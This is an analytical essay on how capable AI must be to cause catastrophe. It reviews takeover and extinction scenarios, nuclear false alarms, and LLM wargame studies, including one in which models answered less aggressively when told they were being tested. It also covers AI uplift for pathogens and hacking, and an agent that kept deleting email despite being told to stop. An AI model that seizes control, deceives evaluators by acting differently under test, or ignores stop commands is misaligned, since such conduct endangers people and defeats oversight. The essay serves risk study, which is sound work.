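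An AI that wanted to take over might also act before it was likely to succeed. Sotala describes two AIs that could each achieve world domination if they prepared for long enough. Each has a reason to act early, because the other might act first. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success today would do better to act now than to wait until a rival had cut its chance to 5 per cent. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people. Sotala says an AI has a "major strategic advantage" if it could cause a catastrophe that killed at least ten million people, even if it could never dominate the world.

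### The RAND study of extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would have disproved this, and the team examined three candidates.

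The first was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, describes three ways AI might cause one. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons through computer networks. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched every warhead held by the nine nuclear countries, more than 12,000 in total, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

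This result depends on the size of today's arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) agrees that a full-scale nuclear war now would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but says one would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. The result also concerns only extinction. An AI would need far less ability to end industrial society through nuclear war than to kill everyone.

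The pathogen scenario came closer to disproving the hypothesis. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than that, a pandemic could leave alive no more than about one person in two million. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them. In the magazine, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In the report, the team is more cautious and says it could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

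The third candidate was deliberate heating of the planet. The team concluded that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat per tonne and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental. An industry on that scale would be very hard to hide, and if people could run it without AI, the scenario is little help in judging how capable an AI must be.

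The team also considered combinations. If nuclear strikes followed a pandemic, the disease might not have to be as lethal. A small population that survived both might die out in a later natural disaster that a larger population would have survived.

The study found that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
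- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

Only the third depends mainly on intelligence. An objective is not an ability, control over chemical plants depends partly on what their owners connect to the AI, and survival without people requires robots, power stations and spare parts.

The first requirement, that the AI has extinction as its objective, is too strict as a general rule. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable because each requires a long series of deliberate actions. But the paperclip maximiser would kill everyone without having extinction as its objective. The requirement should therefore be only that the AI has a goal whose pursuit would kill everyone, and has no other goal that would make it stop.

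Vermeer accepts that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes halting AI development, because people want its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would raise the minimum capability needed without changing any AI.

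### The reply that an AI in control has unlimited time

Critics of the study reply that an AI could take control of the world before trying to kill everyone, and that taking control requires far fewer deaths. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed roughly a thousand people. The Dutch army surrendered the next day, although the country had about nine million inhabitants. Once an AI ruled the world, it could eliminate people by any method, even one that took centuries.

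If an AI had lasting control, most of the obstacles that RAND identified would shrink. It could run chemical plants openly, take its time searching every island, and build the robots it needed before it stopped using human labour. The study mostly tests whether AI could kill everyone while people are still able to resist, so it is a poor guide to the overall chance that AI will cause extinction.

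But the reply assumes the hardest part, which is keeping control. Germany had an army to occupy the Netherlands and officials to govern it, and it still lost control within five years. An AI would need soldiers or robots to enforce its orders, and its rule would have to survive every later rebellion and every rival AI. *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it can require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. Control also would not give the AI a reason to kill people, although permanent control would already mean disempowerment. The reply makes lasting control the important threshold instead of mass killing, but it does not show that this threshold is low.

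An AI may not need force to reach this threshold. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has always been so good that no employee will risk their job by rejecting it. Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, later worked with Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how people could gradually lose their agency. Boudreaux writes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that AI might eventually shape all the options people choose between, and that there may be no clear moment when this happens. The threshold depends at least as much on how many decisions people hand over to the AI as on how intelligent it is.

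### Why intelligence is not enough

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even superhuman intelligence does not by itself make an AI dangerous on a global scale. They say an AI's practical power also depends partly on its autonomy, access, resources, authority and coordination with people and other systems. A model that designs a brilliant plan for taking over a port cannot carry it out if it has no money, no contacts and no connection to the cranes.

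An AI may be able to cause things it has no authority to do. A company may forbid an AI to make payments but leave the password where the AI can find it. Another AI may be allowed only to recommend payments, but a tired manager approves every one. Requiring approval helps only if the reviewers have the time, knowledge and power to refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want assessors to look at what a system can cause as well as what the rules permit.

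Even a limited system could do great damage with a single bad action if it started failures that spread by themselves through a fragile network. But Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this proves that a moderately capable AI could permanently end human civilisation.

They also show how a threshold can appear without a sudden change in the AI. In their illustrative equation, risk follows a smooth S-shaped curve, and the contributing factors can reinforce one another. For example, extra autonomy might add little risk if an AI has no access to important systems, but a lot if it already controls a factory. Risk can therefore rise steeply when several factors increase together. They have not fitted the equation to data, so it can't be used to predict where the steep rise begins.

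The argument's weakness is that a capable AI may be able to obtain what it lacks, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained access. It could also earn money by trading and persuade others to help it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that some systems may obtain further resources, but they treat this mainly as a reason to keep enforcing limits. Withholding resources is a good safeguard against a weak system, but it becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at acquiring them.

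### A badly prepared humanity

If the minimum capability needed for a catastrophe depends on the defenders, careless defenders lower it. Ihor Kendiukhov argued in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) that researchers neglect this possibility. He says most well-known takeover stories are about whether a very intelligent AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. He asks instead whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly to new technology.

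Kendiukhov contrasts his scenario with two others. In one, an AI secretly schemes against people. In the other, from the researcher John Wentworth, early AI produces plausible but faulty safety research, and people wrongly conclude that they can control its more powerful successors. In Kendiukhov's scenario, the AIs are slightly above human level in the relevant fields and cannot rapidly improve themselves. They work with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus, slowly and partly in public. Some people notice and object, but those who could intervene are busy, unconvinced or themselves involved.

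Kendiukhov supports this with real incidents. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward during training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The staff were asleep, so they found out only after the training had finished. At Meta, a director of AI alignment connected an agent to her email and had to run to her computer when it kept deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it. Kendiukhov then imagines worse decisions, such as a ministry ordering a laboratory to switch off its safety filters to help industry, or a company rejecting a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2 per cent.

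The incidents show that skilled people make elementary mistakes with AI. They are weaker evidence about how a government would act after an AI had killed a thousand people, because nobody had much reason to treat a deleted inbox as an emergency. Kendiukhov expects officials to play down early deaths as well, but none of his examples tests this prediction.

One commenter doubted that such AIs could kill everyone. A smaller disaster might still close the chip factories and research laboratories that AI development depends on. In the commenter's example, AIs that are good at hacking but poor at writing secure code fill the internet with scams, viruses and faulty software until people go back to paper and large-scale AI development mostly stops. Another commenter hoped, as Kendiukhov does, for a severe near miss that would make organisations more careful.

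Human incompetence would probably reduce the capability an AI needs to cause the collapse of civilisation much more than the capability it needs to cause extinction. A health ministry that ignores every warning could let a pandemic destroy its country's cities. But even with an incompetent ministry, people on a remote island may survive simply because ships stop coming.

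## Accidents with AI below human level in weapons and infrastructure

An AI can cause a disaster by accident even if it isn't able to plan one. A single wrong output can be enough if people have connected the AI to weapons or power lines. The harm depends mostly on what the AI is connected to and how long people have to step in. When a program orders the wrong spare parts for an army's tanks, a clerk has weeks to cancel the order, but a president may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back when an equally crude program wrongly reports incoming missiles.

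A computer system needs almost no capability to cause a catastrophic accident in weapons or infrastructure. Some of the nearest misses so far involved computers that nobody would call intelligent.

### Two nuclear false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for passing such warnings to his superiors, and Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and less than four weeks earlier their military had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

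Petrov suspected a computer error because he had been taught that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. The computers then reported four more missiles. Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so he had to wait several minutes to find out whether they were real. No missiles arrived. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

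Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm, and even after a confirmed warning, the country's leaders would have made the final decision. He may not have prevented a war single-handedly, but he did keep a false alarm from being reported to frightened people as real.

The American system had failed in a similar way on 3 June 1980. According to The Black Vault's *false nuclear attack warning june 3 1980*, command posts received a warning of a Soviet strike and bomber crews began boarding their aircraft. The operators grew suspicious because their screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. The cause was a faulty computer chip. Kimball (2019) writes that a military assistant woke the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three that morning to report 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call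 to an earlier false alarm, on 9 November 1979. That one began when a technician loaded a training tape and the computer sent its imaginary attack to the main warning centres, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

In 1980 and 1983, people caught the error because they knew what a real attack should look like and the computers did not.

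### What AI changes in warning, advice and decision time

Better AI could prevent some false alarms. A system that compared several satellites with radar might have recognised that sunlight caused the 1983 alarm, and Soviet engineers later fixed the fault by checking against a satellite in a different orbit. But nobody can train a warning system on recordings of real nuclear attacks, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Greater reliability can also make people less likely to question a false alarm. Petrov doubted the computers partly because they were new, and an officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it.

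AI can also influence a launch decision without making it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Under such a promise, an AI could still write the intelligence summary or list the options. If the summary is wrong, the president still makes the decision, but on false information. Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a planning AI that recommends a pre-emptive strike or nuclear blackmail as the way to "win".

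AI could give leaders more or less time to decide. An AI that did an hour's analysis in a minute would give them more time to think. But if both sides used the time saved to react faster, there would be less time to correct a false alarm. The greatest danger is a system that retaliates automatically, because no person would be able to judge that an alarm was false, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, before it responded.

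### War games with language models

Researchers cannot test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they use war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In each game, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

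All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated during the game. Of the four models trained to avoid harm, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2 per cent of their actions or less. GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, launched nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions, and justified one with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

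In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that this tendency to escalate is easy to control. They repeated part of the experiment with one small model and added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and nuclear attacks stopped. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. The result is less comforting than they suggest, because a model whose behaviour changes this much with a short instruction might escalate more with a different one. They also did not measure whether the calmer simulated nations achieved their goals.

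*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

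In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, which became all-out war because Payne had included random accidents that sometimes made an action more extreme than the player intended. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a time limit.

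The rules help explain these figures. The side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made concessions would therefore tend to lose, and the scoring gave no credit for keeping cities intact. Many people would probably use nuclear weapons in a board game with those rules. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

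Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates of nuclear use when they asked models for a single decision instead of a whole game. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios, roughly half of them about escalation in a crisis. On the escalation questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

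The number of decisions in each of Payne's games explains part of the gap between the two studies. With two players and an average of about 16 turns, each game contained roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. That is half the rate he observed, and the rules and the pressure of a continuing conflict probably explain much of the rest.

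The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, some answers were nuclear and others were not. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real differences in military doctrine. A change caused by language alone is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested for this by giving nine models the same decision in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

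Tests may also make models look safer than they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. When he added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and every model's score went down. A defence ministry that announced its safety test in the prompt could therefore approve a model that gives more warlike advice in use than it did in the test.

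In simulated crises, a model's advice can change in response to a deadline, a different language or a stray sentence, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But the simulations can't show how likely a nuclear war is, because they leave out the officials who would read the advice, argue about it and perhaps call the other side. It is also unclear how much worse the models are than people. Rivera and colleagues say that human players in similar games tend to be more cautious, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

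### Drone swarms and robotic armies

Drones can be dangerous without general intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that even a self-driving car has a goal, a model of its surroundings and the ability to change its route. A weapon with similar abilities could find and attack people by itself. They discuss "slaughterbots", the small drones in a 2017 video that recognise people and kill them with explosives. If factories could make such drones cheaply enough, a swarm could become a weapon of mass destruction. Larger vehicles could carry the drones long distances, and solar panels could recharge them between flights.

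Turchin and Denkenberger's main accident scenario is an arms race that ends in an unintended war, with two or more countries sending clouds of drones at each other. They see fewer barriers to escalation with drones than with nuclear weapons. A country could also use drones anonymously and make the attack look like somebody else's, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong enemy. In another scenario, a mistaken command causes a large robotic army to attack people. The robots might carry out the command everywhere at once, even if it were an order to fire on a friendly city that human soldiers might question.

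Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that drones alone would cause a global catastrophe, and think they would more likely add to global instability. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, also judge autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, even with a threshold of only one million deaths across several regions. They cite the weapons' cost and the limits on production, and consider the combination of AI with nuclear weapons much more dangerous.

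Cheaper drones may weaken the argument about cost, but the argument from scale is stronger. A million drones that each killed one person would reach Maas and colleagues' threshold but leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive. A robotic army also needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so an accidental attack would eventually stop unless people kept supplying it. The bigger danger is that a nuclear power mistakes the attack for the start of a war and responds with its missiles.

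### How one failure spreads

Suppose faulty control software shuts down a country's electricity grid in January. Electric heating, most petrol pumps and most card payments stop at once. Within hours, the backup batteries in mobile phone masts run out and water pressure falls. Hospitals switch to diesel generators, but the depots that supply the diesel need electricity to load their tankers. Cold stores warm up, spoiling food and medicines such as insulin. Supermarkets cannot reorder stock, and lorries cannot refuel to deliver it.

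The engineers who must restart the grid also need phones, transport and fuel. They can manage with reserves if the blackout ends within a day, but if it lasts for weeks, the repair depends on services that have failed too.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that computers have made this danger worse, because industries that once worked without them no longer can. Some sites, including nuclear power stations, stores of spent nuclear fuel and dams, also become dangerous without constant maintenance. Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to an animal, in which a very small injury can kill every cell. The comparison goes too far, because a farming village, unlike a cell cut off from its body, can survive without a national grid, although a city of ten million cannot.

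Shared software can spread a failure much further than a power line can, even when no AI makes a decision. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows devices around the world, as McManus (2024) recounts in *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* gives an estimate of $5.4 billion for the direct losses of American Fortune 500 companies.

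### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures hit large companies and US government agencies in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide. On Friday 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted departing flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays the following Monday, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on Tuesday. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) cites an analysis that found this was probably the worst run of outages in 13 years.

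The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times as *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. At the aviation agency, a contractor replacing copper lines with fibre had installed a router that flooded the network with traffic, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

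AI may still have contributed indirectly. It now finds software flaws so quickly that engineers have far more repairs to install. Microsoft fixed 1,235 flaws that November, compared with 63 a year earlier, Observer reports. A hurried repair can break the system it is supposed to protect, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA outage to this kind of repair. If Clayton is right, AI can contribute to an accident in a system it can't access, by giving the staff more urgent work than they can do carefully.

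Reports of Microsoft's failure came from 74 countries and territories within about an hour, according to Global Times' *US tech outages*. But the outages did not cause further failures in electricity, water or food supplies, so engineers could work on each one with everything else still running. More worryingly, The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quotes a Bloomberg report that some Americans had begun panic-buying food, water and batteries. If enough people did that, they could empty the shops while the supply chain was still working.

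### Which accidents could end civilisation

When a disaster strikes one country, others can send food, fuel and engineers. Civilisation is in danger only if the damage is so widespread that hardly anyone can help, and lasts long enough for the survivors to run out of supplies.

| Accident | Likely worst result by itself | What it would take to end civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm or bad advice leads to nuclear war | Destroyed cities and famine far beyond them | A large exchange between major nuclear powers |
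| A drone swarm or robotic army attacks by mistake | Mass deaths in one region | A nuclear response |
| A national electricity grid fails | Many deaths, until repairs and outside help arrive | Similar failures on every continent that outlast food and fuel reserves |
| A widely shared computer service fails | Worldwide disruption and large financial losses | Lasting damage to power, water and food supplies |

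Of these, only nuclear war could plausibly end civilisation with machines that already exist and no further accident. Even then, some people would probably survive, as RAND found. The danger exists without AI, but AI could make nuclear war more or less likely, depending on whether it catches false alarms or adds to them.

A permanent worldwide blackout is much harder to cause by accident than on purpose. Countries run their grids with different equipment and software, so a single fault is unlikely to shut them all down. A software fault also often leaves the generators and cables intact, so engineers can restore an older version of the software and restart the grid. An attacker could look for a weakness in each grid, strike all the grids on the same day and try to destroy the equipment that is slowest to replace.

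## Attackers who use AI to make pathogens or break into computers

A deliberate attack can do damage that an accident is very unlikely to do, but most people who would like to kill on a huge scale do not know how. AI could supply the skill they lack. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI's help than without it. If someone could have found the same instructions in a library, the AI has saved them time but given them little uplift.

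Suppose a man who has never written code wants to shut down a hospital's computers. A narrow tool that lists faults in software is nearly useless to him, because he can't tell which faults matter. An expert assistant could explain every step, but he would still have to carry the steps out, ask the right questions and notice when an answer was wrong. An AI that works independently could do the whole job if he gave it a one-sentence goal and perhaps some money.

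With each successive stage, the AI needs more ability and the person needs less. A narrow tool mostly helps experts, who were already dangerous. An AI that operates independently could also help people who had no chance of succeeding before, and they far outnumber the experts.

### The number of capable attackers

Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass death. If 1 in 100,000 of them is able to, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.01. If AI raises the share to 1 in 100, the expected number is 10, even though nobody has become more malicious.

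| Share who are able to attack | Expected capable attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.99% |

Capable attackers could still fail to cause a catastrophe. The police might catch some of them, and others might lose interest or make a mistake. If ten attackers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent.

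The calculation treats ability and malice as unrelated, which probably overstates the risk before AI. Someone who has spent ten years in a virology laboratory has a career to lose and colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. Long training may therefore keep dangerous skills away from many of the people who would misuse them. If AI replaced the training, it would also remove that protection.

### Narrow tools that design molecules and proteins

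*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration with a narrow tool. Ekins's company used an AI model to invent molecules that might become medicines, and normally steered it away from toxic ones. For a conference on new chemical and biological threats, the team steered it towards toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's cut-off. They included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more poisonous.

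The team made none of these substances. The predictions could be wrong, and a chemist would still have to find a way to make a molecule, obtain the ingredients and survive the work. The tool removed one obstacle, but probably not the main one, since chemists have known about VX for decades. An attacker would also have to make and spread enough poison to reach every victim, whereas a contagious virus spreads by itself. Pathogens are therefore a much more plausible cause of a global catastrophe than chemical weapons.

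In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger worried that one person might use narrow AI to design many dangerous viruses and release them together, causing what they called a "multipandemic". Companies that make DNA to order are an obvious place to stop such a person, and many of them run software that compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested this software. They used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants that might still work but whose sequences looked different. The software missed many of these variants. After its makers updated it, it caught about 97 per cent of those that seemed most likely to work.

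The study is good evidence that AI design tools can weaken a defence that relies on recognising known threats. It also suggests that defenders can fix much of this weakness if friendly researchers find it first. Nobody in the study made the proteins, so the number of variants that would have been harmful is unknown. A protein is not a virus, so an attacker trying to make a pathogen would still have most of the work to do. Updating the screening program also does not help at a company that does not screen its orders.

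### General assistants and the laboratory trial

A general assistant such as ChatGPT can answer questions about every stage of a project, so it could help people who would not know how to use a design tool. AI helps a lot on written tests. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent on the test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 5.1 per cent on the same test with ordinary internet access and 27.7 per cent with AI. Across all the tests in that study, AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

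Laboratory work also requires steady hands, clean technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy. Researchers call these skills tacit because people learn them by practice and find them hard to put into words. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of its kind to test whether AI helps with these skills too.

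In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group, chosen at random, had the internet with AI blocked. The other had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

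The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Taken alone, this result shows no benefit from AI.

The trial is also a very weak test, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

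The partial results favour AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is less reliable than a planned one.

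For the three central tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of about 1.3. If that ratio applied to the 1,000 would-be attackers, the expected number of capable ones would rise from 0.01 to 0.013, rather than to 10. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who infers a thousandfold increase in danger from exam scores. But the comparison is rough, because an average among students may be a poor guide to the most talented or determined people in a group, who matter most here.

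The British government had given a more alarming account two months before the trial came out. Its Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. Both findings can be true, because AI may make a single procedure much easier without getting a novice through the whole sequence, which an attacker would have to complete.

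Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful than they had at first, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells in a dish look like.

### From AI-driven viruses to hacking agents

AI can do far more of the work in a computer attack than in making a pathogen, because a computer attack requires no laboratory work. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a computer virus with some narrow AI inside it. The virus would adapt to different kinds of machine, and its fraudulent emails might look like part of a conversation the victim was already having with a colleague. They thought a country might create such a virus as a weapon and then lose control of it.

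They thought such a virus would cause a global catastrophe only if it infected dangerous machines all over the world, or a few machines with global effects, such as the controls of nuclear weapons. They also described a ransomware virus that uses the ransom money to pay people to improve it or install it on other computers. This would get round the limits of narrow AI, since the virus could keep improving without being able to write code itself.

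In the hacking systems of 2026, the AI is usually a large general model on a powerful server, and a separate program lets it give commands to other computers. This makes these systems more capable than the virus of 2018 but easier to interrupt, because a company that runs a model can cut off a customer who misuses it. A company has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own servers.

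General models have advanced far enough that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for finding and exploiting unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can also earn the rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a browser's protective layer and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

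In Irregular's test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category. "Critical" therefore does not mean that Astra can break into every system.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. On a set of prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still rephrase a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, eight attempts would have a roughly even chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs to watch for misuse, and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

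### The UK test of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the network. The institute's earlier test, The Last Ones, used a weakly defended network with a route through it that the designers had planted, whereas Zero Energy has much stronger protection and no planted route.

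The models had no passwords, and their only goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research computers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but even at that rate an attacker who could try twice would very likely succeed.

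| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

How the models worked is as important as their score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed theories about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. A person could have given the models their goal in one sentence and left them to work unsupervised, which is almost exactly what the independent operator in the hospital example would allow.

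The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside. The institute plans to test models with and without this access in the next version.

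Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

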